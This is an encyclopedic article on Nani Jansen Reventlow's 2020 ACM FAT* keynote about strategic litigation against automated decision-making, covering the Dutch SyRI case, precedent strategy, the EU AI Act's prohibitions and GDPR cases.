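# Nani Jansen Reventlow's 2020 keynote on strategic litigation at the ACM FAT* conference

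## The talk, its audience and how it was received

Nani Jansen Reventlow's *Making Accountability Real* (2020) is a lecture on using lawsuits to enforce rules for automated decision-making. Jansen Reventlow, a Dutch human rights lawyer, gave it in Barcelona on 30 January 2020 as a keynote at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a computer science conference known as FAT* until that year and now as FAccT. She was then director of the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), which helps pay for digital rights cases in Europe and published the transcript.

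Jansen Reventlow argued that even excellent laws change little unless somebody enforces them. Courts can do this, and they can also extend older laws to technology that legislators never foresaw, since legislators often draft without any particular technology in mind. But courts only act on the cases that people bring, and a badly chosen case can set a cause back. She therefore urged her listeners to look first at the laws already in force, choose cases carefully, and treat a court case as one part of a larger campaign. She did not dismiss new legislation, but said people tend to call for it before checking what existing law can do.

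### Strategic litigation and automated decision-making

Strategic litigation means bringing a court case, as part of a wider campaign, to change law, policy or practice for more people than just the claimants (the people or organisations that bring the case). Suppose a city refuses someone a benefit because software scored the application badly. An ordinary lawsuit ends once it is settled whether the applicant gets the money. A strategic lawsuit over the same refusal challenges the scoring software, so that a win also helps the other people it scored. Lawyers also call this kind of work impact litigation, test case litigation or public interest litigation, among other names. Jansen Reventlow set aside the differences between them.

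Some of the wider effect comes through precedent, a court decision that later courts follow or take into account. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) models this in a way that computer scientists may like. A lower court learns a decision rule from a higher court's past rulings, and a litigator chooses which cases to put before the higher court in order to shift that rule. The model is highly simplified and assumes a common-law system, in which lower courts must follow such rulings. It also leaves out the campaign around the case, which for Jansen Reventlow is part of what makes a case strategic. Many European countries do not have common-law systems. However, Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual financial report 2020* (2021) points out that litigators in Europe can achieve effects across the region with a single successful case, because the Council of Europe and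 the European Union each have a top court.

Automated decision-making means using software to make or shape decisions about people. The software can be a machine learning system or a scoring rule simple enough to work out by hand. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) gives examples such as hiring algorithms that marked down qualified women, tenant screening systems that rejected minority applicants disproportionately, and health care software that allotted elderly patients less rehabilitation. In the lecture, Jansen Reventlow used "AI", "algorithmic decision-making" and "automated decision-making" interchangeably, and one of her examples was a statistical model for rating schoolteachers. Her loose terminology matters little in a legal argument, because a teacher who loses a job over a faulty score has much the same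 grievance whether a neural network or a regression produced it.

### The conference

The Barcelona meeting was the third in the series, after New York in 2018 and Atlanta in 2019, and the first in Europe. ACM FAT* (2020) had separate selection committees for computer science, for the social sciences and humanities, and for law, although the organisers still described the programme as centred on computer science. In their welcome in the printed ACM FAT* (2020) programme, the general co-chairs, Mireille Hildebrandt and Carlos Castillo, wrote that they had tried to highlight European issues and research.

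That effort shows in the week's schedule. Before Jansen Reventlow spoke on the Thursday, participants could hear papers on fairness in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018), on the explanations it might require, and on its use in public administration. Monday's tutorials had covered fairness in data protection law and human rights as a framework for AI policy. The law was therefore hardly new to this audience, but litigation was less familiar, as no paper title in the programme refers to a lawsuit.

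The research community had its own reasons to want a talk about enforcement. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) reviewed the conference's 224 publications from 2018 to 2021 and found that work on machine learning and quantitative definitions of fairness had crowded out discussion of policy and governance. They also surveyed people connected with the conference, and respondents generally believed that its research had had less practical impact than expected. The survey is weak evidence, since only 60 of the 918 people emailed replied, but the finding about topics comes from the papers themselves.

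Each of the three keynotes took an hour before lunch and had a discussant. On Tuesday Ayanna Howard, a roboticist then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave *Hacking the Human Bias in AI* (Howard, 2020), about people's tendency to trust robots and other sophisticated machines too much and the biases these machines pick up from human thinking. On Wednesday the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler spoke about technology, productivity and power in market economies. Jansen Reventlow spoke from 12:15 to 13:15 on Thursday, with Janet Haven of Data & Society, a New York research institute, as her discussant. Jansen Reventlow also taught at Columbia Law School, but was the only one of the three speakers whose main job was getting cases into court.

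### The speaker and the Digital Freedom Fund

Jansen Reventlow became known for her work in freedom of expression law. From 2011 to 2016 she oversaw litigation at the Media Legal Defence Initiative, which supports journalists in court. Her website lists work on speech, fair trials, torture and arbitrary detention before domestic courts in many countries, the regional human rights courts of Europe and Africa, and United Nations bodies. She had also treated court cases as part of campaigns before 2020. As a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2016 and 2017, she developed Catalysts for Collaboration, a set of case studies and best practices that, according to her website, encourages digital rights activists to collaborate more and to make strategic litigation part of their campaigns.

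The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) grew out of a meeting of digital rights groups in Berlin in 2016 and started work in the autumn of 2017. By digital rights Jansen Reventlow meant ordinary human rights, such as privacy, equality and free expression, as people exercise them online or as technology affects them. The fund gives grants for court cases and the research that precedes them, and it brings litigators together to plan jointly. It said in its founding statement that it would not litigate or lobby itself. Jansen Reventlow (2020) describes an example of its coordinating work in *Turning Words Into Action*. Dutch groups were suing over SyRI, a government system that used large amounts of personal data to pick out likely benefit fraudsters. Around the DFF's 2019 strategy meeting, the groups found an ally in Philip Alston, a United Nations special rapporteur, and invited him to file an amicus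 brief, a submission to the court from someone who is not a party to the case.

The Digital Freedom Fund was small at the time of the lecture. By the end of 2019 it had made 23 grants, supporting 37 cases in 15 jurisdictions, Jansen Reventlow reported that summer in *Charting DFF's First Chapters* (2020). Its grants for 2019 came to about €510,000. Five years later it had made 125 grants worth some €4.5 million, for litigation and research in 29 countries, according to the fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025). Jansen Reventlow spoke in Barcelona with long experience of litigation, but also as the head of a fund that aimed to increase it. Listeners could reasonably allow for her role at the fund when she called the courts important guarantors of rights.

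### Interest without cases

In an interview with Legal Dialogue shortly before the DFF's first strategy meeting in February 2018, Jansen Reventlow named artificial intelligence and automated decision-making as upcoming issues. AI was much debated at the 2019 strategy meeting, which brought together 48 organisations from across Europe. In a post that November, *Lowering the threshold for strategic litigation on AI and human rights*, Jansen Reventlow (2019) wrote that people in the field felt the urgency and wanted to litigate but brought few cases. Many litigators, she added, had trouble identifying the issues to litigate on and suitable "entry points", meaning the legal rules or procedures that could turn a complaint about an algorithm into a claim that a court can decide.

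This diagnosis rests on what the DFF heard at its meetings and from its network, and nobody had counted cases. Other evidence from the time fits it reasonably well. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which dates from 2018 but was posted later, had already suggested that equality bodies, the public institutions that work against discrimination, could take up strategic litigation on AI decisions. But when Jansen Reventlow (2020) reviewed the previous year's developments in *Looking Back, Looking Forward*, two weeks after the lecture, she listed only a few European court cases about algorithms. A French students' union was demanding that universities publish the algorithms they used to sort applicants. In Britain, the civil liberties group Liberty had lost a challenge to police facial recognition and was appealing. The Dutch groups had just won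 the SyRI case.

Jansen Reventlow's own statements from those weeks differ in tone. According to the abstract on the conference's keynotes page, people were already going to court over facial recognition, predictive policing and software that assesses people's needs for public services. In the lecture, she conceded that there were "not yet good case examples to draw upon" for litigation that would define safeguards for algorithms, and used an American ruling on mobile phone location data as an analogy. The two statements are compatible if she meant that cases were under way but had produced few judgments worth building on. Her timing was also unlucky, because a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI within two weeks after the lecture. The DFF had supported that case, but she had not mentioned it in Barcelona.

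For comparison, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) analyses 168 legal cases on algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, housing and criminal justice. This suggests that a speaker on the same subject today would have enough cases to discuss without relying on an analogy. The number doesn't show how far Europe has caught up, because the sample includes enforcement actions by US federal agencies and is not presented as complete.

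The lecture was part of a wider attempt by the DFF to get European cases started. This attempt also included a litigators' meeting, which the DFF held in Berlin in November 2019 with the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, and a plan for guides for lawyers and technologists. The middle of the lecture follows the two difficulties from the November post. Jansen Reventlow first asked what one can and should litigate on, then went through the available laws, again calling some of them entry points. She did not give the computer scientists in the room a task. Ethicists were the only group outside the law whom she expressly invited into the debate, to discuss which uses of AI a society should forbid altogether.

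### What attendees wrote

Little is recorded about how the talk was received. The transcript ends with the lecture and omits the discussion with Haven. The conference's keynotes page lists a video of the session, but none of the attendees' reports discussed here includes Haven's questions or Jansen Reventlow's answers. This gap matters because a discussant from a research institute might well have asked what researchers could do.

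The clearest first-hand account is Hongsup Shin's *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), a long report with two sentences on the keynote. Shin, who had attended every edition of the conference since 2018, wrote that Jansen Reventlow discussed how litigation can sometimes make industry and government more accountable. According to Shin, she said the best way to build a strategic case is to embed it in something broader and bring activists, policymakers and others together. This agrees with the transcript, where she called it "crucial" that a case form part of a wider strategy or movement. Shin did not mention the GDPR or the question of which uses of AI to forbid, although these take up a good part of the lecture.

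Two other attendees wrote about the conference without discussing the talk. Yona (2020), in "My highlights from ACM FAT* 2020", picked out ten papers and no keynote. Thakkar (2020), a computer science researcher at her first academic conference, wrote in *Neerja en España #11* of her delight at meeting lawyers and professors from other fields, but did not mention Jansen Reventlow. These omissions are weak evidence of indifference, because people who write up a conference tend to focus on what relates to their own work.

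Another attendee, who had expected mostly computer scientists, came away with the impression that almost everyone who discussed accountability treated it as a legal and ethical problem rather than a computer science one. The attendee thought this was right, but warned that engineers might be unpleasantly surprised once laws on responsibility arrived. The attendee also reported a remark by Vidushi Marda, who had presented a paper on predictive policing in New Delhi, that new laws might not be necessary and that it was more important to enforce existing ones. This is close to Jansen Reventlow's thesis and suggests that she was not alone in holding it. The attendee recommended Howard's keynote in a reading list but left out Jansen Reventlow's. The list did include Article 22 of the GDPR, on decisions made solely by automated means, which was the first provision Jansen Reventlow had suggested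 using in court. It is unclear whether the attendee took it from her lecture or from another session on data protection that week.

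## How a court case is meant to change more than one outcome

Courts can enforce laws that would otherwise exist only on paper. Jansen Reventlow said that when legislatures fall behind social and technological change, or decline to act, courts can also protect the rights that legislatures have neglected, if somebody brings a case.

Besides the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, she illustrated this with Malone v. United Kingdom, a 1984 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The court found that Britain had violated the right to privacy by tapping phones without a law that clearly set out when and how the authorities could do so. Britain then passed a law that required a warrant. Lawyers have since relied on the judgment in cases against mass surveillance in Russia, Hungary, Sweden and Britain. But the judges in Malone objected only to tapping without clear rules, so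 their ruling forced Parliament to legislate but left it most of the choices about what the rules should be.

Jansen Reventlow defines a strategic case as one that is meant to change law, policy or practice, is intended to have an effect beyond the claimants, and is part of a wider campaign. Since the first two features concern intentions, a case can be strategic and still fail completely, and an ordinary case can change the law by accident.

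### Five goals and what became of the examples

The lecture listed five goals that such cases can serve.

| Goal | Example in the lecture | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing law or policy | Digital Rights Ireland, against an EU directive on storing customers' communications data | The EU's Court of Justice had declared the directive invalid |
| Changing practice | Houston teachers, against the statistical model that rated them | The school district had settled and reportedly agreed to stop using the model for personnel decisions |
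| Obtaining information | Cases seeking access to algorithms that assign judges or assess welfare needs | No result given |
| Setting safeguards | Max Schrems, against Facebook's transfers of his data to the US | The Court of Justice had struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement, and a second challenge was under way |
| Raising awareness | Liberty, against police facial recognition in Britain | Appeal pending |

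The goals overlap. Schrems's first case, for example, removed an EU legal instrument, as Digital Rights Ireland did, so it could also go in the first row.

Both cases also had consequences that continued for years. The directive in Digital Rights Ireland had required phone and internet companies to keep customer data for six months to two years. After the court struck it down in 2014, several governments kept similar national laws, and the court had to rule on those in 2016 and again in 2020.

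Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, argued that US law did not protect Europeans' data from American intelligence agencies. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, which had allowed companies to send the data to the US. The EU and the US replaced it with the Privacy Shield, which the court also struck down in July 2020, less than six months after the lecture, in the judgment known as Schrems II. A third arrangement followed in 2023. In September 2025 the Spanish newsletter *novedades destacadas 69* (2025) reported that the EU's General Court had dismissed an action to annul it. The General Court is the lower of the EU's two courts, so its rulings can be appealed. Each of Schrems's two victories made the EU and the US negotiate new safeguards, but data kept flowing to the US.

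A later Spanish case, brought to obtain information, produced the kind of result that the lecture lacked. The Spanish government uses software called BOSCO to decide which households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. In 2019 the transparency group Civio found errors that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio went to court for the source code so it could check for more errors, but lost in 2022 and again in 2024. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code validating electricity subsidy applications* (2024), the government relied on a report warning that anyone who knew the code could attack the system, mine cryptocurrency and even reach tax records.

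Spain's Supreme Court took the opposite view in September 2025. It weighed the interests behind the exceptions in Spain's transparency law and ordered the government to provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). Civio still did not have the code at the end of that year, but the precedent may help in other cases before the code arrives. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing requests for algorithms used in social security and public employment services, and will cite the judgment against administrations that refuse.

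### SyRI: one case from start to finish

The Dutch case over SyRI ended six days after the lecture. The government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit, tax and employment fraud. The Hague District Court described how it worked in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Two or more public bodies asked the social affairs minister to run a project and supplied data from up to 17 categories, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education, debts and benefits. A separate agency merged the files, replaced the names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for rarer indicators, and marked scores above a preset cut-off as potential hits. The agency then restored the names, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which hits deserved a risk report.

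A risk report marked a person as worth investigating. It could stay on file for two years, and the authorities had no duty to tell that person about it. They had started five SyRI projects since 2015, all in what the state called problem districts.

Wieringa (2023) reports in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* that a coalition of civil society groups first filed a freedom of information request, in late 2016, but learned little about how the system worked. In March 2018 the coalition sued. The claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy and civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit recipients and two well-known writers. The coalition had recruited the writers largely because they could talk about the case on television.

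FNV, the largest Dutch trade union, heard of the case through the publicity campaign and a talk show, and joined in July 2018. Nobody had planned this, but it helped in two ways, according to *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020). The lawyers got another round of written argument, which they used to address the GDPR and its provisions on automated decisions. The union also had members and volunteers in Rotterdam, where SyRI was in use, who handed out flyers, put up posters and held a neighbourhood meeting. In July 2019 the mayor stopped the project. Hendrickx and Wisman, who both worked for organisations in the coalition, count this as the first victory. Wieringa is more cautious and notes that people informally cited media and public pressure as some of the reasons for the mayor's decision.

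Philip Alston, the UN rapporteur, learned of the case at the DFF's 2019 strategy meeting and submitted a brief that brought the case back into the news. In it, he warned of societies "stumbling zombielike into a digital welfare dystopia". The judges mentioned his support when they discussed whether SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. The fund's meetings therefore contributed to the case, although the judgment does not show how much his brief influenced the judges.

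The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as the country's economic well-being, and is necessary in a democratic society. To count as necessary, a measure must strike a fair balance between what it achieves and how much it intrudes on people's privacy.

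The state won much of this argument. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and said that the government should use new technology against it. They did not require proof in advance that SyRI was effective. They cited Malone on the need for a basis in law, but did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was clear enough to meet that requirement.

The court found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance. The legislation did not reveal the indicators, the type of algorithm or how the inspectorate had validated the model. The state withheld these details even from the court, arguing that citizens might adjust their behaviour if they knew them. It called the model a simple decision tree, while the claimants alleged that it involved deep learning and data mining. The judges could not verify the state's description. They assumed that the state was not using deep learning or data mining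 at the time, but found that the legislation allowed both.

This secrecy affected the balance because people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and outsiders could not tell whether the model linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The judges also objected to the amount of data, finding it hard to imagine personal data that SyRI could not use. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

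The court therefore declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, or that risk profiling is always unlawful. It left the agencies' general power to share data in force, and it refused to order the release of the risk models, saying the claimants could seek them through a separate administrative procedure. It also did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22 of the GDPR, which the lawyers had more scope to argue after FNV joined the case.

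The case has all three features that Jansen Reventlow named. The claimants mainly wanted to get rid of the legislation, but according to Wieringa, one of the coalition's lawyers described the main purpose as public debate rather than the verdict.

The second feature, an effect beyond the claimants, depended on Dutch rules about standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. The court rejected the two writers' claims because they could not show a concrete link between SyRI and their own data. The council of benefit recipients also failed because it had no legal personality. But Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent, so the case could go ahead without a claimant whom SyRI had flagged. Formally, the ruling protects only four organisations and those whose interests they promote, but one of them, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands.

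The writers' involvement shows why Jansen Reventlow thought the wider campaign was so important. Their claims achieved nothing in court, but their publicity helped bring in the union, which took the case to the neighbourhoods concerned.

### What the victory changed

On 23 April 2020 the responsible state secretary, Tamara van Ark, announced that the government would not appeal. This made the win final, but no higher court would confirm the reasoning, and a district court's judgment does not bind other courts.

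Van Ark also said that the government would continue to explore risk models in social security, and Wieringa reports that the ministry wanted to build a new system. The judgment allowed this as long as the safeguards improved. Hendrickx and Wisman write that the case also led the employment agency to begin reviewing its fraud systems and many municipal councils to question local ones. They also mention that the tax authority shut down a fraud detection system, but that followed investigations by the data protection authority, so the lawsuit was at most part of the cause.

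The judgment did not cover other Dutch risk profiling. Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal, and the Importance of Legal Mobilization*, describes how the tax authority selected parents for audits using machine learning that included foreign background among its indicators. It then reclaimed whole years of childcare benefits, sometimes over clerical errors. The scandal involved more than 35,000 parents and led the Dutch cabinet to resign in January 2021. Blokker presents it as an application of SyRI, but the five SyRI projects listed in the judgment include none on childcare benefits, and Blokker uses a different name for the tax authority's system. The distinction matters for judging what the lawsuit achieved, because the court struck down only the provisions on SyRI.

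Wieringa identifies two gaps in accountability that the win did not close. The first was in parliament, where both chambers passed the SyRI legislation without a debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had both criticised the plans. Politicians seem to have regarded SyRI as merely an administrative tool. Because parliament had expressly authorised the system, the case fits Jansen Reventlow's broader point that courts can protect people from a defective legal framework better than it fits the picture of a legislature that lags behind technology. Even so, the judgment came six years after the law took effect.

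The second gap is between what the coalition wanted to discuss and what the court could decide. The coalition asked whether a society should treat its citizens this way at all. The judges could only test the legislation against the Convention, and said it was not for them to set the social value of the interests at stake. Wieringa, who reconstructed the case from released documents, press reports, parliamentary questions and attendance at the hearing, credits the lawsuit and the media campaign with reviving political interest. The timing supports this, but the lawsuit was not the only cause. Members of parliament also had a critical report from one of the projects, which found that SyRI had yielded no new insights and that nobody had followed up its leads. Wieringa recommends closer political scrutiny before a system goes into use, because repair afterwards is so difficult.

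Litigation showed similar strengths and limits in Australia, where it was used against Robodebt, an automated scheme for reclaiming supposed overpayments of welfare. In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) write that tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had all failed to stop the scheme. A class action then led the government to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices. But the parties settled, so the case set no binding precedent on automated decisions.

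Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 Australian litigators, advocates and scholars. Almost all of them saw some role for public interest litigation. The litigators were the most enthusiastic, while several academics preferred regulation that prevents harm. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own networks, so the balance of opinion is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks. One lawyer had no human right to invoke when the government confiscated phones in immigration detention, and relied on property law instead. Another described how a fertility clinic lost a lawsuit against a city council over the harassment of its staff and patients. The defeat showed that the council had no duty to act, which removed politicians' main excuse for not legislating.

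The interviewees explained why useful precedents are rare. Australian law is better suited to a concrete injury to one person than to harm spread thinly over many. Individual claimants face years of stress and may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose, so a good settlement offer is hard to refuse. Terry Carney, a former member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, said that powerful opponents can exploit this by settling cases one at a time to avoid a judgment. He said this had delayed effective litigation over Robodebt. The SyRI coalition was less open to such offers because it wanted the legislation struck down and had not asked for compensation. But such a case does not pay for itself, as the Hague court awarded the winning side €3,250.51 in costs.

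## Choosing what to sue over and under which law

Jansen Reventlow argued that litigators should choose cases carefully, starting with those they have a good chance of winning and then moving on to harder ones. Her two examples came from outside technology. She thought that same-sex marriage litigators had overreached at first, but she praised the American campaign against the death penalty for advancing in small steps.

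### Winnable cases first

In Baker v. Nelson, two men sued because Minnesota would not give them a marriage licence. The state's supreme court rejected their claim in 1971, and a year later the US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in one sentence. The dismissal still set a precedent, and as late as 2014 a federal appeals court relied on it to uphold bans on same-sex marriage in four states. The Supreme Court overruled Baker in Obergefell v. Hodges in 2015, after litigators had spent years on narrower cases, such as challenges to laws against gay sex. The case supports Jansen Reventlow's warning well, because one early defeat gave opponents of same-sex marriage an argument for more than forty years.

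Her European example supports it less. In Schalk and Kopf v. Austria (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to marry does not oblige states to open marriage to same-sex couples. But the judges accepted for the first time that such a couple can have a "family life" that the Convention protects. The court built on this in Oliari v. Italy (2015), when it found that Italy had to offer same-sex couples some form of legal recognition. Jansen Reventlow mentioned that stronger decisions had followed and suggested that litigators had learned from the defeat, but they had also gained a ruling on family life that they could use in later cases.

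The death penalty example has a problem with dates. Jansen Reventlow said campaigners first challenged the execution of juveniles and people with disabilities. They then challenged mandatory death sentences, the long wait on death row, methods of execution and racial discrimination, and only then the death penalty itself. She said this last challenge succeeded but legislation reversed it.

That description fits Furman v. Georgia, the 1972 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. But the two steps that she put first came about thirty years after that direct challenge. The court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in Atkins v. Virginia in 2002, and of people who were under 18 at the time of the crime in Roper v. Simmons in 2005. In the meantime, states had passed new death penalty laws, and the court had upheld some of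 them in Gregg v. Georgia in 1976. Lawyers had also worked in small steps before Furman, for example by challenging how courts chose juries in capital cases.

The history supports a more modest version of her argument, that there is reason to expect narrow wins to last longer than broad ones. The "one giant leap" in Furman achieved a lot by sparing more than 600 prisoners on death row, but the death penalty was back within four years. Atkins and Roper have lasted. In both, the court pointed to the number of states that had already given up the practice, so the litigators were asking for a change that many legislatures had already made. The history does not show that narrow wins add up to a broad one, because the United States still has the death penalty. Narrow claims can also fail, as in McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), where the court rejected a challenge based on statistics about race and death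 sentences in Georgia.

### Her later doubts about winnability

Jansen Reventlow later left the DFF and founded Systemic Justice, which helps communities bring court cases on racial, social and economic justice. In October 2023 she gave the closing speech at a conference on the limits of legal power, according to the Public Law Project's *Annual conference catch up* (2023). In it, she criticised an "at times disproportionate focus" on what is winnable and on setting good precedent.

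She argued that lawyers who fear losing pass up cases that could start a public debate or put pressure on lawmakers. They also look for claimants with spotless records, who are hard to find in communities that the police watch closely. She described a well-known litigator who went looking for such a claimant in a group that was resisting police violence against Black youth, although nobody had asked for a lawsuit. Similarly, some applicants to the DFF proposed to challenge an immigration law without mentioning migrants, and said they would talk to potential claimants once they had a legal strategy.

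In 2020 Jansen Reventlow had used Baker, a same-sex marriage case, as a warning, but in 2023 she counted same-sex marriage among the victories that followed surprisingly many defeats. She said such defeats had rallied support and made campaigners rethink their strategies, and on this view a loss in court can be necessary for a campaign to win.

As in the Barcelona lecture, she treated litigation as one tool among several and recommended a slow strategy to "chip away at the block" where that suits the people concerned. She added that she did not want everyone to rush to court and set bad precedents. In 2020 her main test for choosing a case had been whether it could succeed in court, but she now thought a legally weak case could be the right one if it put an issue on the public agenda.

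She had also changed her mind about who should make these choices. She calls her approach community-driven litigation, and explains in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Nani Jansen Reventlow, the Founder of Systemic Justice* that consulting communities is not enough and that they should be the strategists, while lawyers do the legal "legwork". The Asser Institute's *Strategic litigation* (2025) reports that she made the same case in a December 2025 podcast interview, arguing that the people affected by an injustice are the ones who know the solutions.

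A community can accept a defeat for the sake of its own campaign, but the precedent may also bind people who had no say. Baker, for example, was used against couples far from Minnesota. Jansen Reventlow said that lawyers must consider the interests of people other than their clients, but did not say how to weigh those interests against the campaign.

Her later approach might also lead to fewer cases that are mainly about algorithms. When Systemic Justice first asked communities across Europe about their priorities, technology came up less than she had expected. A further 40 interviews with activists suggested that technology was making existing problems worse in areas such as policing, schools and social services. Communities that choose their own cases may therefore sue over a benefit cut or a police practice and treat the software as one part of the complaint.

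### Red lines and regulation

Jansen Reventlow divided the possible aims of litigation on automated decisions into red lines, which concern whether anyone should use a system at all, and regulation, which concerns how to make a permitted system fair, accountable and transparent. A case about regulation might clarify what counts as effective human oversight or what a human rights impact assessment has to contain.

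She wondered why litigators were not discussing red lines. One of the few proposals she had found came from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, which suggested fully or partially banning applications with "an untenable potential for harm". She could also have mentioned San Francisco, which in 2019 barred its own agencies from using facial recognition. Both examples suggest that litigators were probably silent because judges need a legal rule to apply, as the SyRI coalition found. Jansen Reventlow allowed for this, since she wanted a wider debate to settle the boundaries before litigators enforced them.

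EU legislators have since drawn some red lines in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices, most of them with conditions or exceptions:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
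- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- identifying people in public places by their biometric data in real time for law enforcement

No formal enforcement action over these bans had been reported by April 2026, according to the AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

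The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a further prohibition, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that a company may not sell a system made for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A court that applies the second rule will have to decide which safeguards are adequate, so even a red line can raise questions about regulation.

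The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, people who want to challenge these systems depend largely on older laws, as they did when Jansen Reventlow spoke.

### An old rule and a new technology

With the SyRI judgment still to come, Jansen Reventlow illustrated litigation about regulation with Carpenter v. United States (2018), in which the US Supreme Court applied the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches to mobile phone records.

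Police investigating a series of robberies obtained 127 days of location data about Timothy Carpenter from his phone companies. They had a court order but not a warrant, which would have required stronger grounds for suspicion. The government relied on an older rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a third party, such as a bank. By five votes to four, the court refused to extend that rule to a detailed record of someone's movements and held that the police needed a warrant.

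The case shows that judges can adapt a text from 1791 without waiting for legislators. But they could have applied either of two old rules, and the one that favored the government had more recent precedents behind it. Technology-neutral laws give courts room to protect people, as Jansen Reventlow said, but they also give courts room to decline. The judges also deliberately kept the ruling narrow and left other kinds of location tracking for later cases. Carpenter's own conviction stood because an appeals court held that the police had relied on the law in good faith.

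### The GDPR in court

Jansen Reventlow began her survey of existing laws with the GDPR, which she called "still fairly underutilised" in litigation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. She suggested using Article 22 against systems that reject job applicants, change credit scores or censor online content.

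Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a word that seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, whom the bank then refused. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, since the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it. This is close to what Jansen Reventlow had in mind when she said that the GDPR could help with red lines.

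A second judgment, in February 2025, addressed what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that the credit-check company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

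The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR allows an organisation to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Jansen Reventlow thought litigants could use this against systems that draw on a disproportionate number of data points. Max Schrems tested the principle against Meta, Facebook's parent company. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The reasoning could also help people challenge scoring systems that collect all available data.

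The third provision, Article 5(1)(d), is weaker than the lecture suggested. She said that it requires systems not to process inaccurate or outdated data, but the text obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase such data. Schrems's organisation, noyb, invoked it in 2024 in a complaint that ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered his own children, mixing the invention with real details about his family. Both complaints went to data protection authorities, so neither has yet tested how a court would read the provision. They raise the question of which steps are reasonable when a company cannot easily locate and change a single fact in its model.

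### Equality law, reasons and liability

Outside data protection, Jansen Reventlow named equality law, administrative law and product liability, among others. A British court relied on equality law in the Bridges case, which was about police facial recognition. An Italian court looked more closely at how an algorithm worked, after trade unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over software that ranked its riders and gave those with higher ranks first choice of shifts. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled it late, whatever their reason. The unions did not need a law about algorithms to win. In December 2020 the court, in Bologna, found the system discriminatory because it treated a strike in the same way as a trivial excuse.

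Administrative law obliges public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, and the lecture overlooked some useful cases on this point. In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court ruled on software that assigned teachers to schools, sometimes far from home. It held that the people affected must be able to learn how the algorithm works and that a judge must be able to review it. In April 2020, soon after the lecture, France's Constitutional Council decided the students' union's case about university admissions. It held that universities must publish the criteria they used and say how far they relied on algorithms, but that they can wait until admissions are over, which is late for rejected applicants.

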